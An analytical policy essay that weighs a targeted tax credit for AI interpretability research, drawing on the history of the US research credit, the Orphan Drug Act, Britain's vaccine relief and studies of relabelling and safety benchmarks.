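A more serious problem is that the IRS is losing inspectors, whereas Britain added hundreds around the time it introduced its form. The IRS lost about 27 percent of its workforce in 2025, including 26 percent of the agents who conduct audits. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that the government had eliminated the jobs of 120 of the roughly 260 engineers in the IRS's large-business division. These engineers help judge whether a company's technical work was really research. According to Roberson and colleagues, relatively junior engineers now lead more of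 the audits and often know little about the company's industry.

Roberson and colleagues work for KPMG, which sells help with research credit claims, so they have a reason to stress the need for careful records. But they haven't seen a meaningful change in the number of audits. They say the IRS is using AI to choose which returns to examine, and they expect the IRS to look for credits that rise suddenly without matching growth in revenue or staff. That test could catch a company that relabels its costs, but it would also flag an honest AI developer that just rented many more chips for research.

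AI may also make the new form less useful. Dishonest agents once had to write a believable description of each project themselves, but a language model can now do this in seconds. Inspectors have become suspicious of generic AI-written summaries and compare them with records from the time of the work. This takes staff, and the Congressional Research Service sees no easy way to avoid it, since without documents and oversight nobody can tell whether the work involved real experimentation.

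### Why hasn't the base amount prevented windfalls?

An honest claim can also waste public money, if it pays for research that the company would have done anyway. Congress has been trying to prevent this since 1981, when the original credit paid 25 percent of research spending above the company's average for the previous three years. The trouble was that an extra dollar of research raised the base in the next three years, by twice as much as it does under today's simplified credit. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the credit on that dollar was worth:

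0.25 × [1 − (1/3) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³)] = 0.25 × (1 − 0.829) ≈ 0.043

So a credit advertised at 25 cents was worth only about 4.3 cents. In 1989 Congress replaced the average with a base that depended on the company's ratio of research to sales between 1984 and 1988. Because those years had already passed, doing more research no longer raised a company's base through that ratio. But over the decades, the ratio became a worse predictor of the company's spending. In practice, the minimum base of half of current spending turned the regular credit into a flat 10 percent credit for nearly every company that uses it.

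The simplified credit, added in 2006, went back to a three-year average but used only half of it. This weakened the penalty for growth and let more existing research earn the credit. The simplified credit still targets additional research no better than a flat credit would. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a flat rate of about 8.2 percent would cost about as much and give companies the same incentive, with much less paperwork.

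Its estimate that the credit raises research by 8.6 to 34.3 percent implies that a company that would have spent $100 million without the credit would spend between $108.6 million and $134.3 million with it. Between 74 and 92 percent of the subsidised research would therefore have happened anyway. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Appelt and colleagues found for large firms, the share would be about 97 percent.

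A credit can be good value even when most of the research it subsidises would have happened anyway, because it pays only a few cents per dollar of research. If a flat 8.2 percent credit raises research from $100 million to $108.6 million, it costs $8.9 million and produces $8.6 million of extra research, or nearly a dollar for each public dollar. Credits for large firms would be much worse value, because large firms respond less.

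### Which problems grow when a credit is narrow?

Relabelling is the problem that would grow the most under a credit for only one kind of research. Suppose a company has a research budget of $1 billion and spends $10 million of it on the kind the credit covers. Under a general credit, passing off $10 million of office costs as research would increase its claim by 1 percent. Under the narrow credit, relabelling $10 million of its other research would double its claim. This would also be harder to detect, because the same people may do both kinds of research on the same computers. The Chinese study could detect relabelling because office costs fell when reported research rose, but relabelling one research project as another doesn't change office costs.

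Vague definitions would be the next most serious problem. After 45 years of the general credit, companies and the IRS still dispute whether a tomato plant is a product. A narrow credit would need a second boundary, between one kind of research and another, and no court decisions exist on where to draw it. A strict definition would make relabelling harder, but it could exclude new methods that Congress didn't anticipate.

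Windfalls would probably grow too, though less. An incremental credit for one activity needs records of past spending on that activity, which a company may never have kept separately. The company could also understate its past spending to lower its base. The total windfall would still be small if the credit covered only a small part of the research budget and companies didn't relabel the rest.

A narrow credit could be easier or harder to administer. Inspectors would need rarer expertise, and the IRS has just lost many of its engineers. But the credit would have fewer claimants, so the agency could examine each one more closely, as China did with its high-tech companies.

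Abuse of cash payments should be less of a problem with a tax credit for interpretability. A restaurant can't easily present a new recipe as research into the inside of a neural network, and if only a few dozen companies applied, inspectors could check every claim before payment.

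## Have credits aimed at one kind of research worked?

American companies have been able to claim a tax credit for one narrow kind of research since 1983, when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act. The credit is for clinical trials, which test drugs on people, of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel presents the act as a blueprint for an AI safety credit. Before the act, companies had mostly avoided rare diseases because a new drug costs roughly as much to develop for ten thousand patients as for ten million. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell, had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases by 1982.

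### What did the act offer?

The credit originally covered 50 percent of the cost of trials, and companies could deduct the other half. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate that applied until 2017, a dollar of trial spending cost a company 32.5 cents after tax, instead of the 65 cents it would have cost with only the deduction. The credit therefore halved the cost of a trial, whereas the general research credit lowers the cost of extra research by about 8 percent. In December 2017 Congress cut the credit to 25 percent of trial costs.

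The act also gave companies seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. *Special FDA designations for drug development* also lists research grants, FDA advice on trial design, and a waiver of an application fee that can exceed $3 million. Most studies of the act measure the effect of all these incentives together, not of the credit alone.

At first, to claim the credit, a company had to show that it couldn't reasonably expect to recover its costs from American sales. This was difficult and expensive to prove, and companies hardly responded. In 1984 Congress extended the credit to any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients. That year the number of new trials for rare diseases rose from 16 to 38, while trials for somewhat more common diseases fell from 24 to 22. The credit rate doesn't explain the rise, because it was 50 percent in both years.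 Grants probably don't explain it either, because the Reagan administration didn't budget for them in 1983 or 1984, according to *Orphans in the Market*. Companies may have needed a year to plan their trials, but the new rule was clearly much easier to use.

The old rule's one advantage was that it was meant to exclude drugs that companies would have developed anyway, as additionality requires. A patient count is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to whether a drug would be profitable.

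### Did companies run more trials?

Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were uncommon but had more than 200,000 patients, and counted the new trials for each from 1981 to 1994. For the rare diseases, drug developers started an average of 11.3 trials a year before 1984 and 72.3 a year afterwards, a 6.38-fold increase. For the more common diseases, which the Orphan Drug Act did not help, the average rose 3.63-fold, from 19.3 to 70.1. Dividing 6.38 by 3.63 suggests that the act raised the number of trials for rare diseases by about 76 percent. Yin's statistical model gives 68 percent.

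Both figures assume that trials for the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Only three earlier years are available to check this, and in those years trials for rare diseases were already growing faster (from 7 to 16) than trials for the others (from 15 to 24). The true effect could therefore be smaller.

The act also had its largest effect early, raising the flow of new trials by 182 percent in the first three years and by less than half as much later. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, the flow roughly doubled and then fell back. Yin concludes that companies had mostly been finishing drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. The effect was larger and lasted longer for diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, but there were only nine such diseases, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically clear.

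A simple rule would produce this pattern. A company runs a trial if:

chance of approval × profit from an approved drug > (1 − credit rate) × cost of the trial

Here "profit" means profit before subtracting the cost of the trial. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and the credit pays half. If the left-hand side is $60 million, the company runs the trial only because of the credit. If it is $10 million, the company still won't run the trial. If it is $150 million, the company would have run it anyway, and the $50 million credit is a windfall. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, makes the same point about the rarest diseases, where a credit does less because it lowers costs but doesn't add to the little revenue there is to earn.

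### How did common diseases get into the scheme?

Parkinson's disease has too many patients to qualify for orphan status, but Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained that status for a drug called Spheramine as a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's. Once the FDA approves a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others, so a company could collect the credit for a drug aimed at a small group of patients and later sell it to everyone with the disease. Yin doesn't show that Titan intended this, but uses the case to illustrate "balkanization", the paper's term for dividing up a common disease to qualify for the credit.

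Dividing a disease sometimes makes medical sense, because a drug may work only for patients with a particular genetic subtype. To separate these divisions from artificial ones, Yin looked at which diseases companies divided. Companies seldom divided diseases that were already rare, where they had nothing to gain, and most often divided diseases slightly above the limit. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for subgroups of common diseases about four times as often as other orphan drugs, after adjusting for the size of the group the FDA had approved each drug for.

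Yin estimates that about 25 percent of the trials the act produced were for artificially narrowed diseases. At least 10 percent were relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway for the wider disease. The other 15 percent were new research, but on drugs whose markets were large enough that they shouldn't have needed the subsidy.

### What happened when Congress halved the credit?

The 2017 cut is the best available test of the credit on its own, because the seven years of exclusivity stayed in place. The House of Representatives had voted to abolish the credit, and the drug industry and rare disease advocates lobbied to restore it. When Congress halved it instead, the developers and policy scholars in BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected little effect, because stronger incentives remained.

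The only direct study appears to be a master's thesis. Yang (2022), in *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, compared 17,205 trials for rare and common cancers. New trials for rare cancers rose 22 percent, from an average of 696 a year in 2010–2017 to 849 a year in 2018–2019, while trials for common cancers rose 20 percent. After adjusting for differences between the trials, Yang found a slight relative fall for rare cancers, but it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.35).

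This is weak evidence that the cut did no harm. Two years is a short time in drug development, and the same law lowered the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which may have left companies with more money for research. The credit was also largely irrelevant to the 41 percent of trials that had no industry funding. Still, if the cut had done damage, the number of trials should have grown more slowly for rare cancers than for common ones. Among trials with only industry funding, itrose by 38 percent for rare cancers and 23 percent for common ones, before any adjustment.

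High prices could explain why so little happened. In the example above, halving the credit raises the expected profit that a company needs from $50 million to $75 million, which stops only drugs with expected profits between those amounts. A study reported by RAPS, a professional association for specialists in medical regulation, put the average list price of an orphan drug in 2014 at $118,820 per patient a year, about five times the price of other drugs. At such prices, many orphan drugs may have expected profits well above $75 million.

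Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, suspect that the act now largely rewards drugs that companies would develop anyway. The FDA approved 10 orphan drugs in the decade before the act and 274 between 2006 and 2015, and half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their type. But over the same decades, prices rose and genetic tests made it easier to design drugs for small groups, so the act doesn't explain the whole increase. Orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs also grew, from 7.3 percent in 1995–2005 to 20.6 percent in 2006–2016. Before the cut, the Treasury expected the credit's annual cost to rise from $2.3 billion in 2017 to $15.3 billion in 2027, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017).

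Companies seem to have reacted more strongly to a change in expected revenue. A 2022 law let Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some drugs, and it originally exempted orphan drugs only if they were for a single rare disease. The number of drugs that gained orphan status for a second disease then fell by 48 percent, while first designations held steady, according to BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress*. The figures come from the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, and they count designations, not trials, but the fall was in the group that stood to lose the exemption.

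### Did the credit redirect research or finance it?

Arbel argues that the orphan drug credit worked by changing which project got the next dollar. In Arbel's view, it "did not solve a financing problem", because drug companies already had plenty of money. If this is right, a targeted credit could work even on rich companies that barely respond to ordinary credits.

Some of Yin's results support this. Six diseases outgrew the 200,000 limit during the period and lost their orphan status. New trials for those diseases then fell by 30 percent, while trials for subsets of them that still qualified rose by 285 percent. Companies were clearly choosing projects with the act's benefits in mind, though six diseases make a small sample and part of the shift was the relabelling described above. The credit also fits Arbel's account because, like the general research credit, it provides no immediate cash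 to a loss-making start-up that can't pay for a trial.

However, the evidence is much thinner for the large, rich companies that Arbel has in mind. Yang cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the credit was only 0.3 percent of research spending in 1990–1994. At a rate of 50 percent, this implies that companies spent about 0.6 percent of their research budgets on the trials it covered. Small firms and biotechnology companies probably received a disproportionate share of the credit. According to Yang, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found that some companies choose which diseases to work on for reasons unrelated to the act.

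Yin's results also can't separate the effect of the credit from that of exclusivity. Yin thinks exclusivity had little value, since most orphan drugs had patents anyway. But Crowley, an executive at the drug company Amicus, told BioCentury (2024) that exclusivity was the most powerful incentive in the act, and that the credit helped offset the large sunk costs of trials. No study here divides companies by how much cash they had, as the British study of research tax relief did. Arbel is right that the act changed companies' choice of research, but nobody has shown that the tax credit alone would have changed the budgets of companies that were already rich.

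### Why did other narrow credits attract so few companies?

Britain tried a similar idea in 2003 with Vaccine Research Relief, which gave companies extra tax relief for research on vaccines and treatments for tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS. Hardly any companies used it. HMRC's *RD1 Claims for the R&D tax credit by scheme and financial year* (2015) shows about 10 claims a year, and fewer than 10 in 2013–14, when companies made more than 18,000 claims for research relief in all. The relief always cost less than £5 million a year, according to HMRC's *RD2 Cost of support claimed for the R&D tax credit by scheme* (2015), while the total for all research reliefs reached £1.75 billion.

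The government withdrew the relief from smaller companies after 2011 and closed it to everyone in April 2017. In *Vaccine research relief* (2016), it reasoned that such low take-up meant the relief had no significant effect on companies' research decisions, and said that direct spending would be more effective and flexible. Few companies develop such vaccines, so a small number of claimants doesn't prove that it had little effect. The relief's low cost is stronger evidence, because less than £5 million a year could hardly have changed the research plans of large drug companies.

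The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster have criticised the use of research tax credits for neglected diseases. Kremer calls such a credit a "push" incentive, which pays for effort, while a "pull" incentive pays for a finished product. The tax authority can see a laboratory's wage bill but can't easily tell what the scientists are trying to achieve. A company could claim the credit for malaria research while concentrating on techniques it needs for a more profitable vaccine. Even an honest company might have little reason to finish a malaria vaccine, because most people with malaria can't pay much for one. Kremer and Glennerster therefore favoured a promise to buy the vaccine once it exists.

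The orphan drug credit also pays for research spending rather than results, so a company keeps it even if the drug fails. But the company bears the rest of the cost and profits only if the FDA approves the drug and insurers pay for it, so it has a strong reason to drop hopeless trials and finish promising ones. British vaccine researchers had a similar subsidy but not the same prospect of sales. Paying only for results has a drawback too, because a company must fund years of research and loses all that money if the product fails.

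The American credit for energy research consortia has also had few users. It pays companies 20 percent of what they contribute to a non-profit group that does energy research. The group must have at least five unrelated contributors, and none may provide more than half of its funding. The credit has no base amount, so it applies to every dollar contributed, and its rate is more than twice what an extra dollar earns under the main research credit. Yet Guenther notes that companies use it far less than the main credit and infers that it has little influence on research. Companies may avoid it because they can't easily keep a consortium's findings from the other members, who may be competitors.

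### When can a targeted credit work?

Experience in 1983 and 1984 suggests that a targeted credit needs a test that companies can pass and officials can check. The orphan drug credit has a further advantage, because the FDA certifies the drug before the company can claim its trial costs. Under the general research credit, a company decides for itself what qualifies and may face an audit years later. An outside certifier still has to do the checking, though, and GAO's *Orphan Drugs* (2018) found that FDA reviewers didn't always record the information they needed. Of 148 applications, 26 received orphan status despite missing information, according to BioSpace's *FDA to Streamline Orphan Drug Designation Following Scathing Government Report*. In 23 cases, reviewers hadn't included independent evidence of the number of patients, Pink Sheet reports.

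FDA approval also gives drug research an observable endpoint, because a company must show in trials that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Without an endpoint, more spending may not produce more useful results. A 2025 white paper from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research group, finds that targeted research credits in biomedicine appear to raise spending without significantly increasing innovation. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed Eyal and Arbel's proposal favourably, acknowledges that AI safety has no equivalent of a drug's clear regulatory endpoint.

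The evidence most strongly supports the need for a buyer. A credit can make a moderately profitable project worthwhile, but it can't create a market. Trials for the rarest diseases fell back after a few years, British companies largely ignored the vaccine relief, and second orphan designations fell after a change in what companies could expect to earn.

It is less clear how high the rate has to be. The orphan credit was unusually generous when it seemed to work best, but halving it had no visible effect on cancer trials, and 20 percent wasn't enough to make energy consortia popular. A higher rate brings in projects that were just short of profitable, but it also pays more for projects that were already going ahead and for work on common diseases that companies manage to present as rare.

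## What would a credit for developers' interpretability research buy?

Two proposals for a developer credit are detailed enough to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give developers a 25 percent credit for research in eight areas: AI security, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, safety, fairness, and human-AI collaboration. Interpretability comes under transparency. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on these areas than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive parts removed, and keep a public safety framework covering, for example, risk assessment and incident response. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

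The group's main example of the problem is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team working on severe risks from AI. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Arbel puts the share OpenAI gave the team at 1 to 2 percent.

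A tax credit would have closed very little of that gap. Even with an elasticity of 4.1, the highest estimate from the British reform, a 25 percent credit would only have doubled the team's share, to between 2 and 4 percent. With the elasticity of 0.3 found for large firms, the share would hardly have changed.

The other proposal is *Racing to Safety*, by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, which grew out of their 2025 draft and was published in the SMU Law Review in 2026. They write that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They would combine a research credit with incentives for buyers of safe AI and with "recapture", under which the government takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work. According to Narotzki, their plan in the draft was to start with broad categories of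 spending that officials can verify, including interpretability, and refine them as the field matured. The published abstract no longer lists the draft's escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism.

Recapture would reward results, unlike an ordinary research credit. Suppose a developer has collected $25 million a year for four years and faces a 10 percent chance of a failure that would force it to repay all $100 million. A project that halves this risk is then worth an extra $5 million to the developer. But recapture wouldn't affect a developer that never claimed the credit. It could also backfire if an interpretability team's report of a dangerous flaw in a released model cost its employer $100 million, so the trigger would have to be actual harm or a failure that the developer hid.

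### How much would the 25 percent credit pay?

Americans for Responsible Innovation explains its formula with a fictional developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. In *The Case For AI Security Tax Incentives & How They Could Work*, Haykel calls 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income.

An exemption works like a deduction, though, so at a 21 percent tax rate it would save Matrix $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of the research spending, instead of $10 million. The group calls its proposal a credit throughout, so it presumably means the larger amount, but a bill drafted from the example would provide about a fifth of the stated rate.

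The rule about the previous year's spending is also ambiguous. Suppose Matrix spent $39.9 million the year before. If it only has to exceed that figure to qualify, spending another $100,000 earns it the full $10 million, and without the $100,000 it gets nothing. China's InnoCom programme had a similar all-or-nothing threshold, and companies relabelled costs to reach it. Matrix might not need to relabel anything, because a 5 percent pay rise for the same researchers would raise its spending enough without any new research.

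A hurdle also rewards companies for spreading out their spending. Suppose Matrix has spent $40 million and plans to spend $105 million over the next two years. If it spends $50 million and then $55 million, it clears the hurdle twice and collects $26.25 million. If it spends $60 million in the first year because it has found something urgent, and $45 million in the second, it clears the hurdle only once and collects $15 million.

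Alternatively, the credit might cover only the increase. Matrix would then get 25 percent of $100,000, or $25,000. This wastes much less public money, but it also destroys most of the incentive, because each extra dollar this year raises next year's base by a dollar. At a discount rate of 10 percent, and assuming that Matrix's spending keeps growing, the credit on an extra dollar is worth:

0.25 × (1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 0.023

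That is 2.3 cents, even less than the 4.3 cents a dollar earned under the original 1981 research credit, whose base was a three-year average. The rule would also reward uneven spending. A developer that spends $50 million every year would get nothing, while one that alternates between $40 million and $60 million would collect $5 million every second year for the same total spending.

Haykel's text supports both readings. The example applies the 25 percent to all of Matrix's qualifying research, which fits reading the rule as a hurdle. But Haykel also writes that the rule ensures the credit pays for new rather than existing investment, which is only true if the credit covers just the increase. For a developer whose research budget is growing quickly, one reading gives a large windfall and the other almost no incentive.

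### Where does interpretability end and capability research begin?

Congress could define interpretability research by its method or by its purpose. A definition by method would cover any research that examines a model's internal workings, which an inspector could check from the experiment's code and records. A term like "alignment" would be harder to define this way because it has no characteristic method. But companies also examine models' internal workings to make them more capable, and a definition by method would cover that research too.

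*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as the natural next step for the field. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. The survey describes studies that distributed those rewards using the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. Other work uses findings about a model's internals to steer it towards better answers after training. All of this work would qualify for a credit that defines interpretability research by its method, though its main product is a better reasoning model.

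A definition based on purpose would exclude such projects in principle, but the same experiment often serves both purposes. A tool that reads out the concepts a model uses partway through a problem could show why the model deceived a tester, or why it failed a mathematics question. The inspector would have to decide what the researchers hoped to find, which the researchers themselves may not have known.

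Shared costs are a problem under either definition. Suppose a developer reserves a cluster of chips for $60 million a year and its interpretability team uses a quarter of the hours. Dividing the rent by hours gives a claim of $15 million. But if the team mostly used chips that would otherwise have been idle, the developer would have paid nearly the whole $60 million without the team. The same problem arises with the wages of staff who build software for every research team. An accountant can defend several ways of dividing these costs, and a 25 percent credit would give the company a reason to choose the one that produces the largest claim.

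Judging safety research by its results would not avoid the difficulty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's capability. They gave each model a capability score, which was the weighted combination of ordinary benchmark results that best captured the differences between models. Then they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

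Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or the computing used in training. For chat models, two common tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 78.7 and 62.1 percent with the capability score. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the alignment tests were hardly distinct from capability benchmarks. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks had correlations with capability between minus 28 and minus 43 percent, so more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on them.

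Small differences in how a measure is defined can greatly change what a government pays for. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two standard ways on the same kind of model. One measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the other had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score also rewards a model simply for being right, so a government that paid for better Brier scores would mostly be paying for more accurate models.

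The study left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the results don't show whether progress in interpretability tracks capability. They matter more for the other areas on the list from Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer could describe much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot follow instructions as "alignment", and much of its product design as research on collaboration between people and AI.

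Benchmarks haven't become a much better guide since then. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed test a model with a single exchange, which isn't how people use AI where safety matters most. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, cites a check of 12 models in which four such tests showed little agreement. A research credit pays for spending, so it doesn't depend directly on these scores. But the scores would be little help to officials deciding which research was really about safety or whether the credit had worked.

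### Would a developer bother to game the credit?

Arbel accepts that the most serious objection to the credit is the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research. In response, Arbel proposes audits and argues that labs have little motive to abuse the credit. Labs already have every reason to spend as much as they can on capabilities, so Arbel thinks it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since doing so could damage their reputations.

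This is a good answer to one kind of abuse. A developer that spends billions on capabilities doesn't need to pretend to do safety research to add a few million more. But a developer could also relabel research it was already doing, without diverting any money. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). If it relabelled 1 percent of that, a 25 percent credit would pay it an extra $48 million for little more than the cost of the paperwork. Most of this wouldn't be fraud, because so much of the work serves both safety and capabilities.

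Large companies pay attention to what counts as research for tax purposes. American companies saved more than $100 billion in 2021 through the research deduction and credit, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Meta's treatment of data centres as "pilot models" is the most aggressive recent example from the AI industry. OpenAI also asked the Treasury in June 2026 to relax a rule about rented computers, as described in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026).

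Under the rule, rent counts towards the general research credit only if someone else owns and operates the computer, the computer is off the company's premises, and the company isn't its "primary user". The Treasury wanted to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. An AI developer that reserves part of a data centre for its own use may be the primary user of those chips, and could lose the credit on them. In his column, the law professor Andrew Leahey says he thinks OpenAI has a point, because reserving capacity in someone else's data centre isn't the same as owning it. Asking openly for a rule change is also legitimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leading lab wouldn't care about the boundaries of a credit.

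Arbel's argument has another weakness. If the credit is too small to make a lab change how it describes its research, it is probably too small to make the lab change the research itself, which is far more expensive and disruptive. Arbel expects the credit to influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, but the director may never hear about it, because a finance department can work out the claim after the year has ended.

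Audits would help, particularly with so few claimants, and so would the risk to a company's reputation if the law makes claims public. Neither would help much with work that could reasonably be called either interpretability or capability research, because a company could defend its description in good faith.

### What would the credit buy from a frontier developer?

Suppose a frontier developer would spend $100 million on interpretability without any new incentive. No leading developer publishes the real figure, but this one is plausible. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending in the "tens to hundreds." To illustrate, if OpenAI's ratio were 200, its 2025 research budget would have included about $95 million for safety of all kinds, and if it were 20, about $910 million.

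Suppose also that the developer gets a flat 25 percent credit that it can use at once. An extra dollar of research currently costs a taxpaying developer about 72.5 cents after the deduction and the existing credit. If it could also claim the new credit, and gave up part of its deduction in the usual way, the cost would fall to about 53 cents. This 27 percent drop is close enough to 25 percent to use the simple formula.

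The low elasticity in the table, 0.3, is the estimate for large firms in 14 countries, and the high one, 2.6, is for small and medium-sized British firms. The middle value, 1, is roughly what the orphan drug record implies. The act raised the number of trials by about 51 percent, excluding those for artificially narrowed diseases, while the credit halved their cost. This calculation may overstate the credit's effect, because the act's other incentives may have produced some of the increase.

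The last column assumes that 24 percent of what the developer reports is relabelled, as in the Chinese study.

| Elasticity | Extra interpretability research | Cost of the credit | Extra research per public dollar | The same, with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $7.5 million | $26.9 million | $0.28 | $0.21 |
| 1 | $25 million | $31.3 million | $0.80 | $0.61 |
| 2.6 | $65 million | $41.3 million | $1.58 | $1.19 |

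A frontier developer's response would probably fall between the low and middle rows. The evidence on large firms' total research points to the low row or below it, but Arbel is right that moving people and chips from other projects is easier than expanding the whole budget. Moving them may also be better for safety, since they would come out of capability work. Nobody has measured how readily AI developers shift resources this way. The middle row already assumes a response that includes such shifts, and even there each public dollar yields less than a dollar of research.

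If an interpretability researcher costs $1 million a year including computing, an assumed round number, the credit would add seven or eight researchers in the low row and 25 in the middle row. The pragmatic branch of the field had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers in 2025, so 25 more would be a large addition. Some of the money would go to higher pay rather than more researchers.

The extra projects may also be weaker than the existing ones, because companies tend to do their most promising work first. That would fit the USC Schaeffer Center's cross-industry evidence review, *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, which finds that research tax policies affect innovation much less than they affect spending.

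The credit would be tiny compared with a frontier developer's total spending. A 25 percent credit on $100 million of research would be worth $25 million, before counting any change in spending that the credit causes. OpenAI spent an average of about $53 million a day on research and development in 2025, so the credit would have paid for less than half a day of that work. It would have been about 0.07 percent of the company's total costs of $34 billion. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

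The companies' plans are even larger. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. OpenAI's plan grew from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

A credit this small could still matter, because a manager choosing between two projects should care about a 25 percent discount on one of them, however large the rest of the company is. Credits work so well on small firms because they relieve a shortage of money, but this one wouldn't do that for a frontier developer. A narrow credit also wouldn't cost the public very much if it failed. Three developers in the position shown in the low row would together cost the Treasury about $81 million a year, provided they didn't relabel much of their other research as interpretability.

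### Would a small specialist firm respond more?

Suppose an interpretability start-up spends $10 million a year on research, has few customers and struggles to raise money. If it received a refundable 25 percent credit and had the elasticity of 1.3 found for firms with 10 to 49 employees, it would do $3.25 million of extra research at a public cost of $3.3 million. Ten such firms would do $32.5 million of extra research for about $33 million. The frontier developer in the table would do $25 million of extra research in the middle row, at nearly the same public cost, and only $7.5 million in the low row, at a slightly lower cost.

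As written, the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation wouldn't reach these firms. Haykel describes the credit as being for developers of frontier models, and a specialist that studies other companies' models has no frontier model of its own. It would have little to put in the required public framework about when to stop training or releasing a model. The proposal therefore favours the companies that are least likely to respond to a credit. Congress could fix this by making any firm that does the research eligible and requiring the framework only from firms that train large models.

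The start-up would also need a way to use the credit while it is losing money. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers operating at a loss. If the start-up can sell its $2.5 million credit to a profitable company for 90 cents on the dollar, it gets $2.25 million in cash and the buyer gains $250,000. A refund gives the start-up the full amount at the same public cost. But a sale gives the buyer a reason to check the claim first, particularly if the law makes the buyer liable for mistakes.

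A new credit could also encourage developers to keep research in-house rather than hire outside specialists, who may be more willing to report bad news. The existing rule usually counts only 65 percent of payments to contractors. If the new credit copied that rule, a frontier developer would earn 25 cents on a dollar of research by its own staff but 16.25 cents on a dollar paid to a specialist.

A specialist may also object more strongly to the publication rule. Anthropic earns its money from Claude, so it can give away an interpretability method, but a specialist's method may be its product. A specialist that has already raised a lot of money, such as Goodfire, might treat the credit as a windfall, much as a large developer would. The case for the credit is strongest for firms that are small, short of money and good at interpretability, and there may not be many of them.

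### Which base would waste the least money?

An incremental credit needs a better base than last year's spending. One option is a fixed share of the company's total research budget, with the share calculated from its records before the credit existed. OpenAI, for example, spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and about two and a half times as much in 2025. Suppose a developer with the same budgets spent $40 million on interpretability in the first year, or 0.51 percent of its research budget, and had already planned to spend $100 million in the second. The same share of the second year's budget is $98.2 million, so only $1.8 million of that year's interpretability spending would earn the credit.

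The table compares this design with others. The windfall is what the developer would receive in the second year for following its existing plan. The last column assumes that the developer can use its credit at once and, where the base is last year's spending, that its spending keeps growing.

| Design | Windfall | Reward for one extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of all spending | $25 million | 25 cents |
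| 25 percent of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $25 million | 25 cents |
| Income equal to 25 percent of spending is exempt from tax | $5.25 million | 5.25 cents |
| 25 percent of the increase over last year | $15 million | 2.3 cents |
| 25 percent of spending above a fixed share of the research budget | $0.4 million | About 25 cents |

If the base is tied to the research budget, the credit pays only when a developer gives interpretability a larger share than before, which is the change Arbel wants. But the base may rise faster than interpretability spending needs to, because most of the growth in AI research budgets goes to chips. If this developer had planned to spend $70 million instead of $100 million, the credit would give it no reason to spend $75 million, because it would still be far below its base. The developer also has an incentive to understate its past spending, so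 Congress could ask companies to report it now, before anyone knows whether or how a credit will use it.

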